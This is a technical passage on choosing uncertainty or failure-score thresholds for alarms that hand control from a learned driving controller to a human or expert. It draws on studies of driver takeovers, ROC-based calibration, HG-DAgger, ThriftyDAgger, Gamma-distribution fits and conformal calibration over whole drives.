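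The drive recording often doesn't show why the driver intervened, so Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, had drivers record a spoken explanation after each intervention. Participants recruited at Porsche commuted for a week with a system that controlled speed but not steering. The 17 drivers in the final dataset intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours, about 36 times an hour. The most common reason was personal preference. One driver, for example, pressed the accelerator because the car took a bend too slowly for their taste. Drivers differed considerably, so a threshold fitted to takeovers partly reflects who was driving.

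Takeovers from learned controllers also happen for a mix of reasons. In the logs of Ren and colleagues, 35.8% of the issues concerned navigation, such as failing to make a right turn. A missed turn is an error, but it rarely calls for an urgent alarm. Ren and colleagues also note that drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily or too late. If a driver should have taken over but never did, there is no takeover to label.

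The scores used for calibration should come from before the driver's first input, because once the driver acts, the recording no longer shows only the controller's behaviour. *ValueFormer* (2026), a study of robots, gives this as one reason not to use the log of human control directly as a failure label. Taking scores up to the moment the assistance switches off can be too late. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou analysed, the driver had begun to act before then.

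### What would have happened without the takeover

If a driver brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. The recording cannot show which, because it does not capture what the controller would have done if the driver had not braked.

Simulation can provide an estimate. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, does this:

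1. The simulator starts from the car's position and speed when the human took over, and runs the same software version that was in the car.
2. It checks whether the simulated car would overlap with the recorded position of anyone else.
3. If so, it replaces that road user's recorded movements with a modelled reaction, such as braking, and checks again.

The third step matters because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the human took over and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so replaying that driver's recorded movements behind a car that slows could produce a collision that would not have happened on the road.

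Schwall and colleagues counted 29 simulated contacts and 18 real ones in 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. The researchers describe the simulations as informative but not definitive, and the models use a single fixed reaction for each road user, although real reaction times vary. A near miss also counts as no contact, so a human may have been needed even when the simulation produced no contact.

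Ren and colleagues reconstructed challenging scenes from takeover logs and let the deployed controller drive through them. It failed automated checks, which included collisions, in 29% of the 587 valid scenes. This rate is much higher than Waymo's, partly because Schwall and colleagues included every disengagement, however routine. Ren and colleagues also counted contact with kerbs, and the other traffic in their scenes followed its recorded path without reacting.

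### Letting the controller drive

Computing the controller's uncertainty score on recordings of a careful human's drives avoids takeovers, but the controller's steering then has no effect on the next image. In closed loop, where its steering does affect the next image, a small error moves the car off centre, the view becomes less familiar, and the next error may be larger. The human's recordings may contain no such views, so they can't show whether the score would rise there.

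Zhong and colleagues found that near-collisions were rare in the expert drives used to train SimLingo, a camera-based controller, but frequent when SimLingo drove in a simulator. Collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes. Drives by another controller can't replace a controller's own drives, because the other controller's errors lead to different situations.

A cautious safety driver creates a similar gap by ending each drive before the controller gets into serious trouble. Because early takeovers can prevent failures, Zhong and colleagues collected two separate sets of simulated drives. In one, the expert took over only after a collision, a lane deviation, or a red-light or stop-sign violation. In the other, the expert took over before any of these happened. They used both sets for retraining, but calibration needs drives of the first kind.

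Testers cannot let a car crash on public roads to obtain a label, so a practical calibration set might combine supervised road drives with simulated drives that continue until failure. The road drives show how often the uncertainty score rises in ordinary driving. This combination works only if the score behaves similarly in both settings. A first check is to compare scores from ordinary driving on the road and in the simulator.

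### BATON: predicting when drivers take over

The BATON recordings come from windscreen-mounted devices that film the road and the cabin and log signals from the car. The full collection covers 204.9 hours by 173 drivers in 108 car models. The benchmark uses a fixed subset of 162.1 hours by 150 drivers, with 1,793 takeovers. Some form of assistance was on for about 89 of those hours, so drivers took over roughly once every three minutes of assisted driving.

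Wang and colleagues give a model five seconds of data and have it predict whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds. In the detection task, the data include the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel. The anticipation task leaves out those inputs, and its data must end at least one second before the driver begins to act.

| | Detection | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of windows followed by a takeover | 0.120 | 0.035 |
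| Precision-recall area, counting every window | 0.478 | 0.056 |
| Precision-recall area, counting each takeover once | 0.385 | 0.026 |
| Takeovers in the test drives | 217 | 92 |
| Best recall at one false alarm an hour | 28% | 2% |

The areas in the table are for one type of model, based on simple statistics of the car's signals. Part of the drop from 0.478 for detection to 0.056 for anticipation occurs because the anticipation test has a smaller share of positive windows. Even so, detection scores four times as high as guessing, and anticipation only 1.6 times. Most of the model's apparent ability to anticipate came from signals of a driver already braking or steering. Wang and colleagues also tried cabin video, larger models and up to a minute of earlier data, but none of these raised the anticipation score above 0.070. They conclude that the recorded signals contain little advance information,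 and suggest that eye tracking or physiological measurements might help.

In the 16.1 hours of test driving, a limit of one false alarm an hour allows about 16 in total. Doubling the limit raised the best detection recall only from 28% to 32%. The type of takeover also mattered, with an area per event of 0.72 when only the steering assistance switched off but 0.05 when steering and speed control switched off together.

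BATON also compares its own model with a predictor already in use. The driving network in openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, estimates the probability that the system will soon be disengaged. On the detection task, these estimates reached an area of 0.293, against 0.771 for BATON's model and 0.122 for guessing. The comparison covers only five test routes with 30 takeovers, because the original logs were missing for the rest. Those routes were also unusual, since BATON's model scored only 0.479 across all test routes. With the driver's inputs withheld, only three takeovers remained, too few for a useful comparison.

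BATON predicts what drivers do rather than when the controller errs. If a driver takes over before a planned exit while the controller is driving flawlessly, a perfect BATON model would predict the takeover, but a perfect error detector would give no warning and BATON would count that as a miss. The poor anticipation results therefore don't show that uncertainty scores fail to predict controller errors, though they do show that a system can appear to predict takeovers when it is mostly recognising ones that have already begun.

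### Checklist for a calibration set

- Event definition: Write down what counts as an event, with distances and times, before looking at the scores. Decide whether to include wrong turns, takeovers from personal preference and situations the system was never designed to handle. When the start of a failure is unclear, mark an interval. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), a robot study, annotators mark the earliest frame at which a failure may have begun and the frame by which it has certainly happened. They can also answer "uncertain".
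- Number of independent events: Count crashes, departures or takeovers instead of frames, and report how many drives, routes and drivers they come from. A large total can hide a narrow base: five of BATON's 150 benchmark drivers account for 31% of its hours. The test drives need enough events of their own.
- Conditions covered: List the hours of driving by weather, light, road type and speed. The 2019 training data of Michelmore and colleagues, for example, came only from "clear noon". Include continuous ordinary driving as well as clips of events, because clips alone can't give the number of false alarms per hour.
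- Controller version: Record the exact network, the camera setup and the way the system computes the score, and collect the scores with that version. Schwall and colleagues used the software from the time of each takeover because later versions had already benefited from those same takeovers, which could have made the results misleading.

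## Choosing a threshold from labelled failures and interventions

Once the calibration drives have labels, choosing a threshold is mostly counting:

1. Give every labelled case one score, usually the highest within the stretch. Events and eventless stretches should be equally long, because a longer stretch has more chances to contain a high score. For BATON, Wang and colleagues score each takeover by the highest value in the windows before it, then cut the remaining time into non-overlapping pieces and score those the same way.
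2. Move the threshold down from the highest score to the lowest, and compute recall and the false positive rate at each step.
3. Plot the pairs of rates as an ROC curve.
4. Fix the recall that the alarm needs, and find the thresholds that reach it.
5. Read off the false positive rate at the highest of those thresholds.
6. Freeze that value and run it once on the test drives.

Suppose a calibration set contains five events, with scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20. It also contains ten stretches without an event, with scores of 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.22, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

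| Threshold | Events caught | Recall | False alarms | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 0.00 |
| 0.58 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |

If the required recall is 0.80, the threshold can be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.50, with a false positive rate of 0.20. These drives give no reason to prefer either end of that range. On new drives, a threshold near 0.40 would catch more events, and one near 0.50 would raise fewer false alarms. Catching the fifth event in the current drives would add five false alarms.

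### The 2018 Michelmore study

Michelmore and colleagues carried out most of this procedure in 2018, using the Udacity self-driving car simulator. Both of their networks were modified versions of PilotNet, also called DAVE-2. About a third of the images came from Udacity's training set, and Michelmore's team recorded the rest. They added a mirrored copy of every image, with the steering reversed.

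Neither network drove especially well. The network that predicted an angle crashed about twice per lap. The one that chose among 200 classes crashed at most about once per lap. It picked the exact class for 67% of images, and when it was wrong, it was often off by only a few classes.

On the 200 hand-labelled images, with 128 passes for each, mutual information had an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for variance. The scores came from separate networks that also steered differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty measure.

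Michelmore and colleagues wanted few missed events, because steering wrongly labelled as safe can end in a crash. They therefore chose a mutual information threshold of 0.612, which gave a recall of 0.81 and a false positive rate of 0.28. They report no rates for their thresholds for entropy (3.51) and variation ratio (0.75).

A false positive rate of 0.28 per image is high. At six images a second, the score would exceed the threshold on about 100 safe images a minute. Neighbouring images tend to have similar scores, so the driver would hear fewer, longer alarms, but the warning would still be on for more than a quarter of the time the car was steering safely. A usable alarm would need to pool scores over time, and the pooled score would need its own threshold.

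For the crash experiment, Michelmore and colleagues drew separate ROC curves for crashes two, three, four and five seconds ahead, allowing a quarter of a second on either side of each interval. High mutual information best predicted a crash three seconds later. For that interval they chose a threshold of 0.501, which gave a recall of 0.73 and a false positive rate of 0.28. Warning times differed widely between crashes, which affects how long the driver has to react.

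The same network and score thus needed two thresholds because the researchers had defined the event in two ways. A threshold of 0.612 would have caught at most 73% of crashes, since raising a threshold never catches more. A threshold of 0.501 would have flagged at least 28% of the safe hand-labelled images. A threshold quoted by a supplier is therefore incomplete without the event definition.

### How far to trust a recall of 0.81

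The 200 images were new to the network, but Michelmore and colleagues used them both to choose the threshold of 0.612 and to measure its rates. They report no separate test set for either threshold, so both pairs of rates may be somewhat better than they would be on new data.

Sampling error adds to this. Michelmore and colleagues don't give the number of unsafe images, but suppose it was 40 and the threshold caught 32 of them, a recall of 0.80. The 95% Wilson interval then runs from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the alarm might miss anywhere from one unsafe case in ten to one in three. The false positive rate is less uncertain because it is estimated from the other 160 images. If 45 of those were false alarms, the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.36. Narrowing the interval for recall to five percentage points on either side would take about 250 unsafe images.

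A designer who needs a minimum recall on new drives should therefore aim for a higher recall on the calibration drives. With 40 independent events, a threshold that catches exactly 32 has roughly an even chance of falling short of 0.80 on new events of the same kind. To be 95% confident of reaching 0.80, the designer has to lower the threshold until it catches 37 of the 40. Under the binomial distribution, if the chance of catching each event were only 0.80, the threshold would catch 37 or more less than 3% of the time, but 36 or more almost 8% of the time. Lowering the threshold to catch the extra five events will usually cause more false alarms.

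### What happens to a frozen threshold

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, measured how much the rates change when a frozen threshold is applied to new drives. They built a small monitor that reads a driving network's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the road. They trained it on labelled failures to predict a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route within two seconds. It outputs a learned failure score rather than an uncertainty score, but choosing its threshold involves the same steps.

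Researchers fitted a separate monitor to each of three driving networks in the CARLA simulator, using 132 routes for training and 44 for choosing the threshold. On 220 new routes, they compared this fixed threshold with one chosen on the new routes themselves to keep the false positive rate at or below 5%.

| Driving network | Recall, threshold chosen on the new routes | Recall, frozen threshold | False positive rate, frozen threshold |
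|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.68 | 0.72 | 6.4% |
| UniAD | 0.71 | 0.72 | 5.5% |
| VAD | 0.79 | 0.69 | 2.7% |

Only the frozen results resemble what a driver would experience, because nobody has labels for future drives. For VAD, the frozen threshold was too high for the new routes and missed about a tenth of the events that the other threshold caught. For DriveTransformer, it was too low and exceeded the 5% limit. Both errors are moderate, but the new routes came from the same benchmark. A change of city or camera could well cause larger errors.

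Freezing the threshold also appeared to change which monitor was better. On the 44 original test routes with DriveTransformer, Liang and colleagues compared their monitor with one that measures how much the car's recent plans and controls have changed. With misses counted as zero, their monitor gave an average warning of 0.70 seconds against the other's 0.63 when thresholds were chosen on the test routes, but 0.62 against 0.71 when thresholds were frozen.

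The change in threshold can't fully explain this reversal. With its frozen threshold, the rival monitor flagged 12.6% of the frames before failures instead of 14.5%, which implies that the threshold was higher. But its event recall rose from 0.51 to 0.60, and raising the threshold can't catch more events on the same drives with the same scores. Something else must have differed between the two evaluations, so the results on the new routes are the better evidence.

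### HG-DAgger: a threshold from human interventions

Labelling failures takes time, but a driver's takeover labels the moment with no extra work. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) used these moments to set a threshold. The method is a variant of DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), in which a partly trained network drives, an expert supplies corrections, and the corrections are added to the training data. It builds on *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), which left users to choose the thresholds themselves.

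In HG-DAgger, the human watches the network drive, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the human's driving during these recoveries joins the training data. The network is an ensemble, and its "doubt" combines the variances of the steering and speed outputs:

Doubt = √(Var(steering)² + Var(speed)²)

The software logs the doubt each time the human takes over. After the last round of training, it sets the threshold to the mean of the final quarter of the log. With 80 interventions, for example, it would average the last 20. Kelly and colleagues leave out the earlier entries because they came from less trained networks, which are less like the final one.

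The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane, one-way road. The network received measurements such as position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacles, but no camera images. To test the threshold, the researchers started some simulated drives from states where doubt was below it, which the method classifies as safe, and others from states where doubt was above it.

| | Started inside the region judged safe | Started outside it |
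|---|---|---|
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Road departures per kilometre | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Average length of a departure | 1.6 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

Collisions were 12 times as frequent outside the region as inside it, and road departures were 20 times as frequent. Kelly and colleagues drew both groups from the same limited range of speeds, headings and positions to avoid just comparing hopeless starts with easy ones. But the starting positions spanned a width of 12 metres, and the road was 6 metres wide. Some cars may have started outside the road, probably more often in the high-doubt group, which could explain part of the difference in rates.

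In a separate test on 40 random layouts, they mapped where doubt exceeded the threshold and compared this map with the areas that were off the road or occupied by parked cars. The learned threshold was close to the best value on every measure they tried. The network in that test came from experiments with a real car, which drove among simulated obstacles with a safety driver on board.

Neither test used the threshold to hand control to a human. Kelly and colleagues left automatic switching to future work, so their results show that the threshold separates riskier states from safer ones, but don't include recall or false alarm rates for handovers.

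### Why the mean is a poor cut-off for an alarm

Many interventions happen when the doubt is below the mean. Suppose the doubts at the eight interventions in the final quarter of the log are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0. The mean is 0.6, and six of the eight values are lower. An alarm set at 0.6 would not have sounded for those six interventions unless the doubt had risen above 0.6 earlier. Variances often include a few very large values, like the 2.0 here, that pull the mean above the median, so more than half of the interventions can easily fall below the mean.

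A low percentile fits the purpose better. In this example, a threshold just below 0.3 would have flagged six of the eight. The log contains no scores from uneventful driving, so it can't be used to count the false alarms that threshold would cause. The horizontal axis of the ROC curve requires those scores, which the car can record during the same drives.

Using uncertainty scores logged at the moment of intervention also sets the threshold too high, because the alarm has to come before the human takes over, when uncertainty may still be lower. Scores from a few seconds before each intervention would be a better basis.

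Another problem is that every doubt value in the log comes from an earlier network, because the final network finishes training after the last intervention. An engineer can correct this by replaying the recordings through the final network and recomputing the values. The recordings should be ones that the final network didn't train on.

Counting takeovers unrelated to controller error as failures lowers the threshold and adds false alarms, because the controller's uncertainty was correctly low in those cases. Uncertainty is also low when a human takes over from a network that is confidently wrong, but those takeovers are real misses and have to stay in the count. Reviewing the recordings is the only way to tell the two kinds of takeover apart.

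### Learning the threshold by trial and error

Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, test different thresholds on a simulated car. Their algorithm trains the driving network first and then searches for the threshold, although they describe the two as being learned simultaneously. Control passes to a model predictive controller, an automatic expert that plans ahead using a model of the car's motion and revises its plan 40 to 60 times a second.

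The search uses the cross-entropy method, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of candidate thresholds from a normal distribution.
2. For each candidate, let the network drive until something unfamiliar appears. From then on, switch to the expert as soon as the uncertainty exceeds the candidate.
3. Award one point for each time step that the network stays in control after the disturbance, and T points if the run succeeds, where T is the maximum number of steps in a run.
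4. Keep the best candidates, fit a new normal distribution to them, and draw again.

The points for staying in control are necessary because the expert usually drives better than the network. Without them, the search would return a threshold of 0 and the network would never drive.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart whose mass suddenly changed. They then simulated a one-fifth-scale rally car driving at 5 metres per second, with an obstacle that the network had never seen. The search found thresholds that handed control to the expert early enough to avoid the obstacle, but the researchers note that the uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal".

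These thresholds wouldn't suit a human driver, because the search moves towards the latest handover from which the automatic expert can still recover. The reward is higher for any successful run than for any failed one, and among successful runs it increases the later the handover happens. An automatic expert can respond within a fraction of a second. If a person needed two seconds, the same car would travel another 10 metres before anyone steered.

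The search also ignores false alarms in ordinary driving, because the threshold only takes effect once the disturbance appears. An engineer could fix both faults by adding a realistic reaction time to the simulated expert's response and testing the threshold on long uneventful drives, with a penalty for each alarm. The result would then depend on the size of the penalty, so a human would still be choosing the trade-off, though less visibly.

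### Driving research from 2025 and 2026

The score can be learned from human corrections. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a second network to predict whether a human would intervene. Its target is −1 for the human's action and +1 for the driving network's action if the two differ by more than a set amount. Another training term spreads high values back to earlier moments, so that the system can request help before the mistake.

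In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, from the MetaDrive simulator, the car in front suddenly turns right. The human judges that help is needed, but the ensemble's variance stays below its fixed threshold. In another, the variance triggers a request on a curve that a better-trained network can already handle. These are single examples, but across their experiments they report a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over ThriftyDAgger, an uncertainty-based method.

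A score of this kind could catch some confident errors because it targets disagreement with a human instead of disagreement within an ensemble. It would catch them only in situations similar to those the human corrected. It still needs a threshold, which Cai and colleagues update as the driving network improves. If the network no longer changes after release, that reason for moving the threshold no longer applies.

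Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, move the threshold from moment to moment. Their system predicts a few steps ahead and combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with a measure of uncertainty into a danger score. It also measures novelty, by how badly it predicted what just happened. The threshold falls as novelty rises:

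Threshold = max − novelty × (max − min)

Here max and min are limits set in advance, and novelty ranges from 0 to 1. The expert who takes over may be a person or a program.

This is less of a departure from a fixed threshold than it seems. Moving the novelty term to the other side shows that the car hands over when

danger + novelty × (max − min) > max

This is a fixed threshold on a combined score. An engineer can compute the left-hand side for every labelled case and draw an ROC curve as before, keeping the difference between the limits constant. The moving threshold may improve the ranking of cases, but the limits still need calibrating.

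*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a threshold set at a percentile of recent uncertainty values, because the right level is unknown in advance and shifts as the network learns. This makes sense for rationing an expert's advice during training, but it would be risky in an alarm, because a threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 5% of moments whether the drive is calm or dangerous. In steadily thickening fog, the threshold would rise along with the uncertainty scores. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026), a robotics study, instead fixes the threshold first and trains the ensemble to keep its actions within that distance of the expert's.

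Other researchers ask whether a takeover would help. Zhong and colleagues simulate the next moments and leave the network in control if its own plan avoids the predicted collision. Otherwise, the expert takes over only if it can still find a collision-free path and either the collision is imminent or repeated checks confirm a less urgent conflict. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a navigating robot on whether past interventions helped, and report fewer unnecessary alerts. Under the same approach for a car, a failure in dense fog would be labelled as an event only if a handover could have helped.

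Preset triggers are also still used. In *TakeAD* (2025), a simulated expert takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the network's by more than 0.2. This works for collecting training data because the expert can run alongside the network throughout. A car on the road has no such expert, so its alarm has to rely on a score that the car can compute alone.

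## Choosing a threshold from normal driving alone

The methods in the previous section all need data from failures or takeovers. A controller good enough to test on the road produces few of either, but every uneventful trip provides more data on normal driving. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) give another reason not to rely on failures. Unexpected conditions are by definition missing from the training data, because builders who knew about them would have used them to train a better network. The alternative is to record how high the score gets during normal driving and set the threshold near the top of that range.

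A threshold chosen from normal driving alone controls only the rate of false alarms. If the score came from a random number generator and the threshold were set at its 95th percentile, the alarm would go off in 5% of normal stretches, as intended, but also in only 5% of events. The share of events caught depends on how far the score rises before them, which can't be measured from normal drives.

### The empirical quantile

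The simplest method is to sort the nominal scores and set the threshold so that the accepted share of them lies above it. With 1,000 nominal windows and an accepted rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. At an accepted rate of 0.1%, only one window lies above the threshold, so the threshold depends on the one or two most extreme windows, and another week of driving could change it substantially. At a rate of 0.001%, an engineer would need 100,000 windows to expect even one above the threshold.

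*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses the same quantile to limit how much of a person's time the robot takes. The method trains robots for manipulation tasks, such as threading a ring over a peg. The supervisor sets a budget for the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help, and the software then sets two thresholds from the states the robot has already visited. For a budget of 1%, the novelty threshold is the 99th percentile of the variance across an ensemble, and the risk threshold is the 99th percentile of the estimated chance of failing the task. The method includes the risk threshold because a robot can also fail in a familiar place where the task allows little error. The robot calls the human when either value exceeds its threshold.

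In the peg task, with a budget of 1%, novelty triggered switches at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe both as approximately within the budget, but together they total almost 2% because each trigger was given the full 1%. Splitting the budget between the triggers would keep the total near 1%.

The robot takes back control under stricter conditions than those for calling the human. Its estimated risk must fall below the median, and its proposed action must be close to the human's. This prevents control from switching back and forth when a score hovers near the threshold. With help available, the trained robot succeeded in all 20 test runs, compared with 73 of 100 without it. In a separate test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. They intervened 7.9 times on average, compared with 10.0 and 22.1 times under two earlier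 methods in which the robot also decides when to ask for help.

A budget fixes how often the controller requests help, regardless of the danger. If the controller needs help in 3% of situations, a 1% budget leaves at least two thirds of those situations without it. If it needs help in 0.1%, at least nine in ten requests are unnecessary. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators may be available. That makes sense for staffing, but a car doesn't need less help at night. A company could use a budget to work out how many requests its remote operators would receive, but it would still need labelled failures to learn how many emergencies would not trigger a request.

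### The Gamma fit

Engineers who want a very low false alarm rate from a short recording can fit a curve to the nominal scores and read the threshold off the curve. Stocco and colleagues introduced this for driving with SelfOracle, the monitor based on image reconstruction. In the version that Grewal and colleagues use, the procedure has four steps:

1. Let the controller drive in nominal conditions and compute the score for every image.
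2. Divide the drive into windows of equal length that do not overlap, and keep the highest score in each.
3. Fit a Gamma distribution to these maxima.
4. Set the threshold at the chosen quantile of the fitted curve. A quantile of 0.99 corresponds to an expected alarm in 1% of nominal windows.

The Gamma distribution covers positive numbers, usually with a long right tail, and has two parameters, shape and scale. A quick way to fit it is to take the mean and variance of the scores and set shape = mean² / variance and scale = variance / mean.

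The Gamma curve has some justification for SelfOracle, whose reconstruction error is an average of squared pixel differences. If those differences follow normal distributions, their squares add up to roughly a Gamma distribution. Stocco and colleagues call this a reasonable approximation, and they fitted the curve to the errors of single images. The argument does not apply to the highest score in a window, or to an ensemble's variance, whose typical size changes from one bend to the next. For those scores, the Gamma curve is a convenient shape that must be checked against the data.

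Checking is easy in the middle of the range and close to impossible at the end. Suppose the nominal window maxima have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A Gamma curve and a log-normal curve can both match those two numbers, and they give these thresholds:

| Quantile | Expected share of nominal windows with an alarm | Gamma threshold | Log-normal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 1.94 | 1.95 |
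| 0.99 | 1% | 2.51 | 2.68 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 3.27 | 3.85 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 3.98 | 5.18 |
| 0.99999 | 0.001% | 4.67 | 6.71 |

The choice of curve hardly affects the threshold at the 0.95 quantile, but changes it by more than 40% at 0.99999. If the scores are really log-normal, an engineer who uses the Gamma curve to set the threshold at 4.67 will get an alarm in about one in 4,300 nominal windows instead of the planned one in 100,000. The engineer would not detect the mistake from a few hundred windows, because scores that high are rare under both curves.

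Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in 72 simulated runs with rain, snow and changes between day and night. It predicted 77% of crashes and road departures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. All of these disturbances alter the camera image, and SelfOracle is best suited to detecting such changes.

### Results on 265 simulated failures

Grewal and colleagues applied the Gamma fit to the variance from dropout and from ensembles, and set thresholds at the 0.95, 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999 quantiles. They measured how well each threshold predicted 265 simulated failures one, two and three seconds ahead. The F3 scores below are percentages averaged over three benchmarks: extreme weather, moderate weather and deliberately damaged networks.

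| Score | Quantile | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Average | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.999 | 96 | 93 | 80 | 90 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.999 | 96 | 94 | 85 | 92 | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.999 | 100 | 99 | 84 | 94 | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 0.99 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 76 | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 0.99 | 81 | 74 | 67 | 74 | 46.9 ms |
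| SelfOracle | 0.99 | 89 | 75 | 61 | 75 | 12.8 ms |

Ensembles scored 90% to 94% on average, and dropout scored 73% to 76%. Running more dropout passes did not help, and the lowest score was with 64 passes. Most of the gap between the two methods came from dropout's false alarms. Its precision was only 36% to 37%, compared with 78% to 96% for ensembles, while its recall was 88% to 92%, compared with 94% to 96%. The ensembles' lead over SelfOracle was statistically significant, but the difference between dropout and SelfOracle was not.

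Every method was worse at predicting failures three seconds ahead, the interval that matters most if a person has to look up and take the wheel. In extreme weather, however, the 50-network ensemble still predicted every failure that early.

The computing times are low enough for a car with a small steering network. Grewal and colleagues measured them on a desktop processor without using its graphics card, and ran the ensemble's networks in parallel. Five networks took less time than 32 dropout passes and gave better predictions, but training had to be run five times. Each network is only about 4.7 megabytes, so these times are weak evidence of how long large driving models would take.

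The F3 scores are probably somewhat inflated. For each method, Grewal and colleagues report the quantile that worked best on the failures used for evaluation, which someone with only nominal drives could not have identified. The choice of quantile mattered little for ensembles, which did well at every quantile, but dropout got worse above 0.99. They also tried 30 ensembles and 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes, and present the best three of each.

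The nominal data are even more limited. The thresholds come from one nominal simulation per benchmark, and the same simulations seem to have supplied the windows for counting false alarms. (According to the paper's method section, false alarms were counted on nominal runs, but the results section describes precision as measured in anomalous conditions.) In the timing test, two nominal laps produced 11,031 images. If the simulations used for the thresholds were of similar length, each held a few thousand images and far fewer windows. The 0.999 quantile would then lie at or beyond the edge of the data, and the 0.99999 quantile would lie entirely in the fitted tail. The ranking of ensembles above dropout is more dependable, because it held for every quantile. The study gives much weaker evidence that a threshold at 0.999 will raise an alarm in one nominal window out of a thousand.

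### Conformal calibration with whole drives

Split conformal calibration limits false alarms without assuming any curve. It uses ranks in place of a fitted distribution, and it can take a whole drive as its unit, so neighbouring images that resemble each other do no harm:

1. Set aside n nominal drives that played no part in training the controller or designing the score.
2. Record the highest score in each drive.
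3. Sort these n maxima from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the limit α, the accepted chance that a nominal drive contains any false alarm, and compute k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
5. Use the k-th smallest maximum as the threshold, and raise an alarm when the score goes above it.

With 200 drives and a limit of 5%, k is 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, rounded up to 191, so the threshold is the 191st smallest drive maximum. If the next nominal drive is of the same kind as the 200, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It causes an alarm only if it is in the top ten places, so the chance of an alarm is 10/201, or just under 5%.

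A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 drives. With fewer, k is larger than n and no recorded score is high enough to be the threshold. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest maximum of all. Some formulas return a threshold even when there are too few drives. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) caps the rank at n, so with 200 drives and a 0.1% limit, its formula would return the highest of the 200 maxima. The chance of a false alarm would then be 1 in 201, about five times the limit.

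The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration drives and the new drive is equally likely. Drives picked at random from one pool meet this condition. The new drive must come from the same mix of roads, weather, traffic and software as the calibration drives. It must also be about as long, since a two-hour trip has more chances than a ten-minute one to reach a high maximum. A later section covers what happens when the condition fails.

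A limit on false alarms per drive is much stricter than the same limit per window. If a ten-minute drive has 60 independent windows, a threshold at the 0.95 quantile of single windows would give a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance to 5% would mean allowing a false alarm in fewer than one window in a thousand.

Hoxha and colleagues show on real traffic data that a whole-drive guarantee requires a much larger safety margin. Their monitor estimates quantities such as the clearance ahead from overhead images of recorded Waymo scenes, each 8.8 seconds long, and subtracts the margin from each estimate. They set the margin with 1,066 calibration scenes and a limit of 10%. For a basic check of the clearance ahead, the margin was 0.81 when it only had to be sufficient at one randomly chosen moment per scene, and the monitor could confirm 98% of moments as safe. When the margin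 had to be sufficient at every moment of the scene, it rose to 5.96, and the monitor could confirm only 71% of moments as safe. Hoxha and colleagues calibrate prediction errors, not uncertainty scores, but anyone setting a handover threshold must choose between the same two guarantees, and the stronger one makes the alarm less sensitive.

The calibration drives also have to be labeled correctly. Suppose 9 of the 200 drives labeled nominal contain events that nobody noticed, and these drives have the nine highest scores. The 191st smallest maximum is then the highest one from a truly nominal drive. The expected chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.5%, but the threshold is now too high to catch events like those nine. Checking the highest-scoring drives by hand takes little time and finds the mistakes that matter most.

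### What "on average" means

The 5% limit holds on average over calibration sets. Suppose many teams each collect 200 drives from the same pool and compute their own thresholds. Some happen to draw calm drives and set the threshold too low, while others draw difficult drives and set it too high. Averaged over all the teams, the chance of a false alarm in a new drive is just under 5%, but for a single team it can be higher or lower, and the team can't tell which.

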